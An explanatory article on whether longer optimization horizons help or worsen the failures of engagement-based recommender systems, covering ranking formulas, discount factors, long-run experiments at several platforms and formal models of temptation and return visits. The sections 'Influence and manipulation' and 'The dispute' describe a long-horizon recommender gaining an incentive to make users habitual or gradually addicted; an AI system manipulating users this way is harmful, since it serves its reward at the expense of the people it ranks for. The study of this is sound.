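# Do longer optimization horizons reduce or worsen the failures of engagement metrics?

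## What is a recommender's optimization horizon?

A recommender system selects items, such as videos, posts or products, from a large collection and ranks them for a particular person. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, X, YouTube and Pinterest, and most of them rank items by predicted engagement, meaning the actions a user takes on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Systems that maximize clicks tend to promote clickbait, the titles and thumbnails that attract a click and then disappoint. One proposed fix is to count later consequences, such as whether the person comes back next week.

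A recommender's optimization horizon is how far into the future engineers count the consequences of its choices when they train or select it. Researchers disagree about whether a longer horizon reduces the failures of engagement metrics or worsens them, partly because they use "a longer horizon" to mean different changes to a platform.

### How a feed ranks items

X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what the 2025 release does when a user opens the "For You" timeline. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the probability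 that the user will like, reply to or repost it. A weighted sum of these probabilities is the post's base score. After some adjustments and safety filters, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write a post's score as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of engagement type k and wₖ is its weight. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose the model gives one post a 1% chance of a reply, 10% of a repost and 40% of a like, and gives a second post 3%, 1% and 10%. The first scores 0.435 and the second 0.465, so the second ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, with replies cut to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the scores would become 0.35 and 0.21, and the first post would rank higher. The weights are the company's judgment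 of what each reaction is worth. Companies revise that judgment often, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023).

No term in this formula refers to the future. Narayanan explains why in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Companies care about revenue and satisfied users who return, but they have no good way to connect a single ranking decision to these results. Engagement gives feedback on every post within moments, so it serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people really want.

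Engagement is a decent proxy for retention, which is whether and how often users come back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of researchers and staff from seven large platforms, and reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention compared with a chronological feed. Unlike engagement, retention describes a person rather than an item, and companies measure it by daily active users or sessions.

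Still, people click before they have seen the content, so the proxy can diverge from the value it is meant to measure. Many workshop participants had found that items with higher predicted engagement scored lower on their platforms' own measures of quality. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure, but the gap shows that engagement and satisfaction are different quantities.

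### The feed as a sequence of decisions

The usual mathematical model for choices with delayed consequences is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a project at Pinterest, defines them for a video feed as follows.

- The state is what the system has on record at a given moment: a numerical summary of the user's interests, plus the most recent videos and the user's reaction to each.
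- The action is the next video, which the system picks from a catalogue of about 100 million.
- The reward is a number that scores the result. In general it is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much like X's formula; in the Pinterest experiments it was the predicted probability that the user saves the video.
- The transition is the rule, usually a matter of probabilities, that leads from one state and action to the next state. Here the newest video and the reaction to it enter the record, the oldest pair drops out, and the session ends when the user leaves.
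- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future loses weight.

The system's objective is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the present choice, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. If γ is 0, the system is myopic, meaning that its training takes account of only the immediate response to each choice. Ben Ayed and colleagues used a γ of 0.75. At that value, a reward four steps ahead counts for about 32% as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten steps ahead for about 6%. If γ were 0.99, the reward ten steps ahead would count for about 90%.

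The horizon can change which video a system recommends. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a save, but half its viewers then close the app. Another has an 8% chance, and only one viewer in ten leaves. If the viewer stays, the rest of the session is worth 0.2 saves. A myopic system picks the first video because 0.10 is greater than 0.08. With γ at 0.75, the first is worth 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.175 and the second 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.215, so the system picks the second.

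Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward to maximize such a sum over a whole sequence of actions. The Pinterest team ran the trials in a simulator that used their existing one-step model to predict how users would react, then compared the result with a myopic ranker in a live test on 40 million users. Videos watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%, saves by 3.69%, and sessions with ten or more interactions by 4.71%. Ben Ayed and colleagues describe this as greater user satisfaction, but the gains are all in counts of actions and session length, which don't establish that users were more satisfied. The horizon also ended when the user closed the app, so the "long-term" reward covered only minutes.

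### Four meanings of a longer horizon

Raising the discount factor is one way to lengthen a horizon. It changes how many later rewards the training adds up. The horizon's length in days also depends on how long each step lasts.

A second way is to use a reward that arrives later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), also from Pinterest, defines the ideal reward as 1 if the user returns and is active within a set period after a recommendation, and 0 otherwise. A model can forecast that outcome for a single recommendation without summing over any sequence. In practice, return visits are sparse and late, and it is hard to credit one to a particular image among the many a user saw.

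Wang and colleagues therefore looked for earlier signs of return. They took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and asked which behavior on a given day preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users became that active. Saves and deep exploration of related images were associated with a higher chance of the change. Plain clicks and light browsing across many topics were associated with a lower chance, once the team adjusted for how much each user had seen. The predictions were modestly accurate (an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and based on correlation. A system that rewards saves because they predict return optimizes for the long term only to the extent that saves still predict return once the system encourages them.

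The third change is to run a longer experiment before launch. The training stays the same, but the company waits longer before deciding which version to keep. Waiting can change the measured effect a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook test of a semi-chronological feed in which time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a separate three-month test in 2020, time spent on Facebook fell by an average of 20%. The two feeds may have differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the ten-day figure clearly didn't capture the full effect.

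Finally, a company can use long-run metrics to choose its models and set its goals. This choice of metric is separate from the length of its experiments. The company could run a year-long test and judge it by clicks, or set a yearly target for daily active users and approve every feature after a week-long test.

These changes act at different places in an organization. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can "maximize" something:

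| Level of objective | What it guides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, prevalence of content that breaks the rules |
| Holdback | Team goals over 6–12 months, by comparison with a group of users who did not receive the new features | Changes in daily active users, impressions and quality |
| Launch | The decision to release a feature, after a test of 1–2 weeks | Changes in clicks, impressions and quality |
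| Value function | The formula that ranks items for a user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

X's weighted sum is a value function. A higher discount factor or a later reward changes the predictions that go into such a function. Longer experiments belong to the launch and holdback levels. The comparison at the holdback level is a holdout experiment, which keeps a random group of users on an older or different version, often for months or years.

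A feed can have a short horizon at one level and a long one at another, as Pinterest's home feed does. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for "shallow closeups", in which a user taps an image to enlarge it, leaves it within a second and does nothing useful in the rest of the visit. The ranking model estimates the probability of a shallow closeup for each image, and the scoring formula multiplies that probability by a weight and subtracts the result from the image's score. The penalty doesn't account for anything the user does after that visit.

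Pinterest used a much longer horizon when deciding how to set the penalty. The first version set the cut-off at one second for everybody, and the overall figures for the home feed improved. Extended measurement then showed retention and engagement trending down among users outside Pinterest's core group. The team changed the cut-off to half a second for those users, retuned the weights and ran a month-long test. Total time spent rose by 0.35%, and the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups. The team chose between versions of the ranking model using information about users' behavior over the following month, which the model itself had not learned.

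A ranking model can predict only immediate reactions even when the company keeps the versions that bring people back. Anyone arguing about what a "long-horizon recommender" has reason to do therefore needs to specify whether they mean the model or the company's process for choosing which versions to keep.

### Influence and manipulation

Suppose a woman who rarely watched political videos now watches them every day. The feed may have changed only what she does, by putting such videos at the top of the screen. It may have changed what she wants, so that she would now look for them elsewhere. Or it may have changed what she believes, for instance about how common crime is in her city. The platform's log could look the same in all three cases.

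Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give an example of how little the log contains about a user. Alice and Bob each click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recorded state is identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless in their model, which combines everything hidden about the user into one variable, but the distinctions matter when interpreting experiments. An increase in viewing does not show that users' tastes have changed, and even a change in taste would not show that their opinions have.

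Any of these kinds of influence can be innocent, as when a news feed corrects a reader's false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) proposes four considerations for deciding when influence amounts to manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people in this way raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if its behavior makes sense as part of a reasoning or planning process towards an objective, rather than as an accident. Intent in this sense does not require consciousness. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, since people can resist an attempt they know about. On one account discussed in the paper, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it.

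The clear cases of manipulation have all four features. Carroll and colleagues do not require every feature, and they note that philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Changing the default on an organ-donor form, for example, works through people's inertia but may still do good. Harm is also hard to measure because we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and people's tastes and views change even without a recommender.

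### The dispute

The argument for longer horizons is that they account for the delayed effects of clickbait. A misleading thumbnail gets a click immediately, but the disappointed viewer then abandons the video or opens the app less often. A myopic system ignores this later behavior. When later behavior counts, items that leave people dissatisfied lose some of their advantage over items that people are still glad of afterwards. The usual precedent is YouTube's change in 2012 from maximizing clicks to a measure that included watch time.

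The case against longer horizons also starts from the fact that present recommendations affect later behavior. If a system's reward depends on what a user does next month, it can raise that reward by finding better items, but also by making the user more habitual, more predictable or easier to please. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a sufficiently capable system optimizing over many steps could do so gradually. They add that the incentive does not guarantee the behavior, because limited data or insufficient training may prevent a system from finding the strategy. Formal models in which a user's wants change over time make this concern more precise.

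## Have longer-run metrics reduced clickbait in practice?

The case for longer horizons assumes that clickbait eventually harms a platform more than the first click helped it. When Facebook built a system to detect clickbait, its staff looked for headlines that exaggerated the article or withheld information readers needed to understand it. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) gives the example "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", when apples are bad only for people who eat too many every day. A reader who clicks discovers this within seconds, but the platform has already recorded the click. Any loss of trust may take weeks or months to affect the platform's metrics.

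A few companies have run tests long enough to measure the later harm from clickbait, and in two well-known cases an early gain from low-quality content turned into a loss. Those tests gave the companies a reason to keep their measures against clickbait, but they are weaker evidence that a ranking model trained on long-run outcomes would have identified clickbait by itself.

### How people learn to ignore ads

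Google's search advertising team published one of the more careful measurements of a delayed effect in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). People who see poor ads become less willing to click on ads in general, which the team called ads blindness, and people who see good ads become more willing. The team explains that an ordinary A/B test, which shows random groups of users different versions of a product, has trouble detecting these learned changes even if it runs for months. Changing the number of ads on a page changes the number of clicks immediately, and small drifts in this direct effect can hide the much smaller effect of learning.

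To solve this, the team added a second stage. In the first, which lasted about three months, one group might see more ads than the other. In the second, both groups saw identical pages, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. To follow the learning while it happened, the team also showed the new version to a fresh random sample of users each day. These users saw the same page as the long-exposed group but had almost always seen the old version before, so the gap in clicking between the two groups on a given day measured the learning up to that point.

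Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. A curve of that shape shows how the length of a test can decide its result. Suppose a change that lets in more bait raises activity by *a* percent at once, and eventually costs *b* percent as users adjust. After *t* weeks the net effect is

a − b(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

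where τ is larger the more slowly users adjust. Take *a* = 0.4, *b* = 1 and τ = 20 weeks, which are invented values. The effect is then +0.30% after two weeks, zero after about ten weeks and −0.53% after a year. A company that decides after two weeks will launch the change.

Google used its long studies to make two changes. In 2011 it changed its ad-ranking formula to give more weight to users' satisfaction after the click, and it cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the cut as good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures. Three-month studies are too slow for routine decisions, so the team fitted simple models that predict the learned effect from ad quality and used them to judge shorter experiments. The models worked less well for changes to the page's design. Because the experiments randomized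 users, they could not measure how advertisers responded.

Notifications raise a similar problem, because each one may bring somebody back today and make the next one easier to ignore. A model that predicts taps will favor people who are likely to tap, including many who would have opened the app anyway. On Instagram, Meta (2022) instead targeted the notifications that its model predicted would make the most difference. It sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that lowers the score of repetitive notifications. Daily volume fell again and the click-through rate rose, although dropping notifications that few people tap can raise that rate by itself. The results suggest that a platform can send fewer notifications with little loss of engagement, but Meta didn't report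 how the effects changed over time in either case, so they don't establish that the benefit grows.

### Two results that changed sign

Facebook ran a much longer comparison on its feed. It kept a random group of users on a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, the parts that raise or lower a post's score based on some measure of its quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that the largest effect came from switching off the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than users with all the quality terms.

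YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it began demoting sensational, tabloid-style videos in 2015. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. In its 2021 account of its recommender, YouTube mentions only the later gain, a 0.5% increase in watch time over two and a half months compared with not limiting such videos.

In the usual launch test of a week or two, the quality terms would probably have looked like a cost at both companies.

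Only partial information about these two experiments is public. The Facebook result comes from leaked documents and a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the decline was at two years, or separate the effect of clickbait from that of the other missing terms. The YouTube result comes from Cristos Goodrow, the executive who ran its recommendations, and the company had an incentive to publicize a case in which responsible behavior helped its business. Large platforms run many experiments, and nobody outside them knows how often a long test reverses the result of a short one, or how often removing low-quality content permanently reduces activity.

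Both companies identified clickbait before they measured the long-run effects of demoting it. Facebook's staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by hand, and the company then used a system that picked out phrases common in the misleading ones. YouTube had to decide what counted as tabloid content before demoting it. The later long-run measurements gave the companies evidence that demotion was worth the short-term drop in engagement.

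Training a ranking system on return visits alone would be much harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed method for finding the ranking weights that maximize retention. Finding them by experiment would require many large, long experiments. Observational data is plentiful but biased, because people who click on different things also differ in other ways. The quality classifiers provided information that would have been hard to get just by waiting longer.

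### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube reduced one kind of clickbait without a classifier by giving watch time more weight than clicks. In 2011 its recommender maximized clicks. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a thumbnail that promised footage, find a fan talking about the match in a bedroom, and then click on another video of the same kind. The recommender counted both clicks as successes, even though neither video showed the match. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that watch time would become the leading signal, although clicks would still count.

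Views on YouTube fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider in *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) that, as he recalled, just as many people kept visiting the site and watch time rose significantly. He also remembered calls from people whose income had collapsed. One had quit his job to make what Goodrow called misleading videos, and complained that he would now have to go back to work.

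Most platform experiments miss the effect of a new metric on what creators make. In a typical A/B test, both groups of users choose from the same stock of videos. If creators respond to the metric by making less clickbait, both groups benefit and the comparison doesn't show the improvement. A site-wide change affects which videos are worth making, so its effect on clickbait could be larger than a test on a sample of users would suggest.

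There is less evidence that the change improved retention than its reputation suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as a case in which clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. But in the 2021 post they cite, Goodrow reports the fall in views and gives no figure for retention. In an earlier interview, he said the number of visitors held steady.

Accounts of watch time differ too. In another post from 2012, YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising. Softpedia, a trade publication, reported in *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* that total time on the site fell along with views, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. YouTube had better data, but it also had a stake in the answer. It published no comparison with a group that kept the old system, so other changes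 in 2012 may explain part of what happened.

YouTube's switch to watch time is a poor test of long horizons, because watch time accumulates within minutes of the click. YouTube extended the horizon somewhat by crediting a video for the further viewing it led to in the same session. But most of the reduction in clickbait probably came from measuring what happened after the click, which doesn't require waiting days or months.

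After replacing clicks with watch time, YouTube needed another measure to tell whether that time was well spent. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then YouTube had adopted "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in surveys. Most viewers don't answer the surveys, so a model predicts their ratings. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommender had focused on satisfaction since 2016. Fortune also reported that the company had two newer measures, total time on the site and "quality watch time", which affected search results and advertising as well as recommendations.

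### Ranking for return visits today

Some companies now build predictions of return into the ranking formula. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Meta asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". They collected 63,708 responses in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They surveyed people who had skipped the video as well as those who had watched it, so that the sample would include skipped videos.

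The researchers then checked whether the survey answers helped predict who would come back the next day. Their baseline model already used 28 days of each person's history, that day's activity, and details of the video and the user. Adding the survey answer raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83% and its AUC from 0.830 to 0.860. For people with little history on the platform, the AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.700.

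To use this in a live feed, Meta needed an estimate for every pair of user and video, and surveys cover very few of them. A second model therefore predicts the probability that a given person would answer "likely" or "very likely". If the probability is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus in the final ranking. If it is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows as the probability falls. Anything in between keeps its original score.

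In a 14-day A/B test reported by Bakhshi and colleagues, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three extra sessions in every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Signs of annoyance changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The drop in complaints probably means the feed contained less clickbait, but the researchers did not publish a separate result for clickbait.

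The paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value", which overstates what a next-day outcome and a two-week test can measure. In the version published in May 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call the outcome "short-horizon retention". The difference matters because in Facebook's earlier experience, the users with more clickbait were still ahead after a month. A small gain in sessions after 14 days doesn't show what the effect would be after a year.

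Pinterest has run a longer test of a return signal. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained a ranking model to predict whether a person would save an image and then go back to it. A revisit counted if the person saw the saved image again the same day, or tapped on it within the following six days. The A/B test ran from late April to late June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved images within the week rose by 1.18%, total time in the app by 0.39% and active users by 0.10%.

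The new signal also increased saves most for topics with a high predicted chance of a save and revisit, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, while finance, health and quotes tended to lose saves. Images about health, parenting and crafts had high save rates but low revisit rates, possibly because a person can follow a set of instructions once and not need to look at them again. A reward for revisiting would give such images little credit, however useful they were. Jiang and colleagues also note that early revisits may partly reflect that some people were going to be active anyway.

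Pinterest's penalty for quickly abandoned images comes closer to targeting clickbait directly. Wang and colleagues found that users were more likely to end their visit after a very short look at an image than after a longer one. The first version of the penalty drew activity away from other parts of the app, which helps explain why its early figures were misleading. With the corrected version, users hid and reported fewer images.

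All of these systems use a signal from the same day or week as a proxy for a later outcome. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* describes a podcast recommender at a large audio streaming service that explicitly optimizes for outcomes that take weeks or months to appear. The recommender performed substantially better than approaches based on short-term proxies. This is evidence that a longer horizon can work in the model's objective as well as in the company's choice between models, though podcasts differ from a feed of headlines and thumbnails.

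### Whether the users were better off

The experiments measure activity much more precisely than they measure welfare. Meta could detect a change of 0.03% in sessions. But platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted said that answers to questions about overall satisfaction with a platform are so noisy that most ranking changes have no detectable effect on them. In one of the few positive results, a 2018 Facebook test of ranking for "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.

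Broader outcomes are even harder to change. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the same set of changes, comparing them with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being. Across the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues review, effects on well-being, polarization and similar attitudes are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. They caution that this doesn't prove platforms have no such effects, because an average can hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people, and tests on individual users don't measure how publishers adapt.

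Facebook users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms became less active over two years, most likely because a worse feed drove some of them away. The users who stayed more active were not necessarily better off, since higher activity could also come from habit. None of the published figures separates habit from benefit.

Meta's survey data gives a further reason to distinguish activity from value. Bakhshi and colleagues asked a separate sample of 76,263 people, "Was this video worth your time?" Across types of content, the answers were fairly strongly correlated with answers to the question about returning. Yet adding the answers about worth did not improve the forecast of who would come back the next day, which remained 78% accurate. The behavioral history may already have contained any predictive information in those answers. But a company that chose its survey questions by whether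 they improved this forecast would have dropped the question about worth.

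## Does a user's return show that the product gave value?

Opening an app is a different decision from scrolling to the next video. The person isn't yet looking at anything the feed has picked, remembers how earlier visits turned out, and could do something else instead. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform". If someone makes that choice every day for a year, an outsider needs a good reason to say the app does nothing for them.

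Retention also has practical advantages, since every user supplies data on it and it can reflect benefits that no survey asked about. The platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted had noticed that the actions that best predict long-term retention tend to take effort or show intent, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post. We would expect roughly this pattern if people come back for things they value.

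The argument works only if people make wiser decisions about whether to come back than about whether to keep scrolling. Several formal models separate the two decisions, so we can use them to work out how far a return is evidence that the product gave value.

### A user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, treat a user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and they take its preferences to be what the person actually wants. They compare the feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the chips may love them, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. A well-meaning host who refills the bowl because it is empty can make things worse. The platform in the model also wants its users to be happy, but it can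 observe only what they do.

Four quantities describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while the user still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise have done in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When one does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

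A visit then has two phases. In the first, the user still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the user has had enough, but system 1 prolongs the visit by another p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

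System 2 decides whether to begin a visit, although it cannot always end one. The user visits only if the expected net benefit is at least zero.

Suppose the items are videos, with W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The first phase lasts five videos and is worth 5. Now suppose the platform picks increasingly moreish content while W, v and q stay the same.

| p | Videos per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
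| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

As p rises, viewing doubles while the benefit to the user falls to zero. Any further rise makes a visit worse than staying away, so viewing drops to zero too. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who delete their accounts "cold turkey" are often among the heaviest users. Someone who can't rely on stopping after five videos can still decide not to start. The platform can't foresee this from session length, which is highest just before the user leaves.

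Long sessions can be valuable. If p were 0 and q were 0.875, people would also watch eight videos per visit, but the visit would be worth 8 instead of 2. Moreishness can also come with real value. If each video were worth 2 + p, the net benefit would rise from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, and fall to zero only at about p = 0.9. Engagement can also mislead without temptation. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching longer than one short video that answers the question, because it takes longer to get to the point.

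Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. For example, if moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, every video is worth within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible visit averages five videos, then the user loses at most about 0.73 out of a benefit of roughly 5. However, a platform can't tell from viewing time whether it meets those conditions.

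### What the threat of quitting achieves

A platform that looks only at the present visit would keep raising p. One that also counts future visits has a reason to stop before the user leaves, which is the simplest argument for a longer horizon. In this example, however, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the level of moreishness that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. The user keeps returning but would be just as well off doing something else.

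The result is less bleak when users differ and the platform has to treat them alike. Suppose the value of people's alternatives is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2 per video. With p at 0, everybody visits and watches five videos. With p at 0.75, those who visit watch eight, but half the people have left, so the average across the whole population falls to four. A company that measured only the length of visits would think it had improved the product, while one that counted active users, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, would see people leaving, and would see it happen gradually instead of all at once.

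How well this protects people depends on how much the value of their alternatives varies. If everyone's alternative were worth between 0.9 and 1.1, total viewing would peak at about nine videos per visit, and the average user would keep a net benefit of only about 0.9. A feed that could estimate when each person would leave for their alternative, and adjust to it, would bring the net benefit even closer to zero.

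Real users rarely go from daily use to none in a single step. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a more gradual rule: the rate at which users return rises while the value of the recommendations exceeds a natural rate of decay, and otherwise falls towards zero. Interest also declines with extended use. Under a rule like this, a falling rate of return is an early sign of low value, which gives the company time to respond.

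Users can also try to improve their feed without leaving it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who refuse some recommendations to teach the algorithm what they want, giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Suppose the singer holds the listener for ten songs at a time and calm music for four. If the algorithm maximizes listening, the person has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time to make calm music the better choice for it.

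Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon for how far ahead users look. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up with what suits its objective. The required foresight can be considerable, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, reduces it. So a listener may keep accepting the singer's songs only because objecting wasn't worth the effort.

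### Inferring value from the timing of returns

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a visit shows only whether the expected benefit is above or below zero. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer more from when people come back. Kleinberg's model treats returning as purely deliberate, but theirs allows impulse to affect the decision to return as well as the decision to keep scrolling. Their key assumption is that the effect of impulse fades sooner than the effect of usefulness. A tempting session may bring someone back within hours, but a useful one raises the chance of a visit for longer.

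They express this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a user arrives is a constant base rate plus a contribution from every past visit. If a visit took place s units of time ago, it contributes

α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s).

The first term is the impulsive effect and the second is the effect of utility, the session's real value to the user. α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits that the session directly triggers through each effect, and they depend on what the user saw. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the impulsive effect fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

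Because the content varies from one session to the next, the platform can learn from the data which kinds of item precede a short burst of visits and which precede a longer rise. For each user, the method estimates one set of tastes that best explains the fast effect and another that best explains the slow effect. The platform can then rank items by the second set alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method recovers both sets correctly if the two effects decay at different rates and the content is varied enough. The proof also requires that what a user sees does not depend on the timing of their earlier visits. This condition is hard to meet in a live recommender, which normally reacts to a user's history.

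The proof shows that one can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but treating the slow effect as utility is an assumption about people that the proof cannot establish. If an app created a habit that faded slowly, the method would count that habit as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behavior, and they accept that people may keep returning to an app that fails their long-term goals. They still expect returns to be a better guide to utility than engagement is, on average, and cite earlier evidence linking utility to long-term retention.

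They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the same model. The estimates of the user's tastes were very poor when the two effects faded at the same rate, but good when one faded four times as fast as the other (β₁ = 4, β₂ = 1). In the second case, ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of impulse and utility, which stood in for engagement, achieved only about half as much once the tastes behind impulse and utility were even slightly opposed. The test of decay rates used about a million sessions from one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. A platform could pool data from similar people, but it would have to assume that their impulses and values are also similar.

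In this model, later returns are better evidence of utility than early ones. Suppose those two decay rates are per day, and a session directly triggers 0.4 extra visits through impulse and 0.1 through utility. Utility then accounts for 20% of all the extra visits, but about 83% of those that come more than a day later, because the impulsive effect has almost gone by then. Simply adding up returns over a longer period would not help in this way, since the total would still include the early, impulsive ones. A company has to give late returns more weight than early ones, which is the opposite of what a discount factor does.

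For the same reason, Agarwal and colleagues warn against using their model to maximize daily active users. A platform could increase that number by making every session so tempting that the impulse to return never has time to fade. They use return times to infer what people value and then recommend it, rather than rewarding the returns themselves.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

Another approach is to combine what people choose with what they say afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 observation that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later say they dislike them. In principle, we can learn about both impulse and value by comparing the two reactions.

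In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give every item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value the user gets from consuming the item, and temptation is its immediate appeal. People choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two. Their ratings are also based on a weighted average, but with more weight on enrichment, because people usually reflect more when rating an item than when choosing it. This difference in weights makes it possible to separate the two scores.

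Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a gossip video has 3 and 9. If choices give enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75, the documentary scores 3.5 and the gossip video 7.5, so the user watches the gossip video. If ratings reverse those weights, the documentary scores 6.5 and the gossip video 4.5. Someone who knew the weights could calculate each video's enrichment and temptation from its choice score and rating. In practice, the platform has to estimate the weights too.

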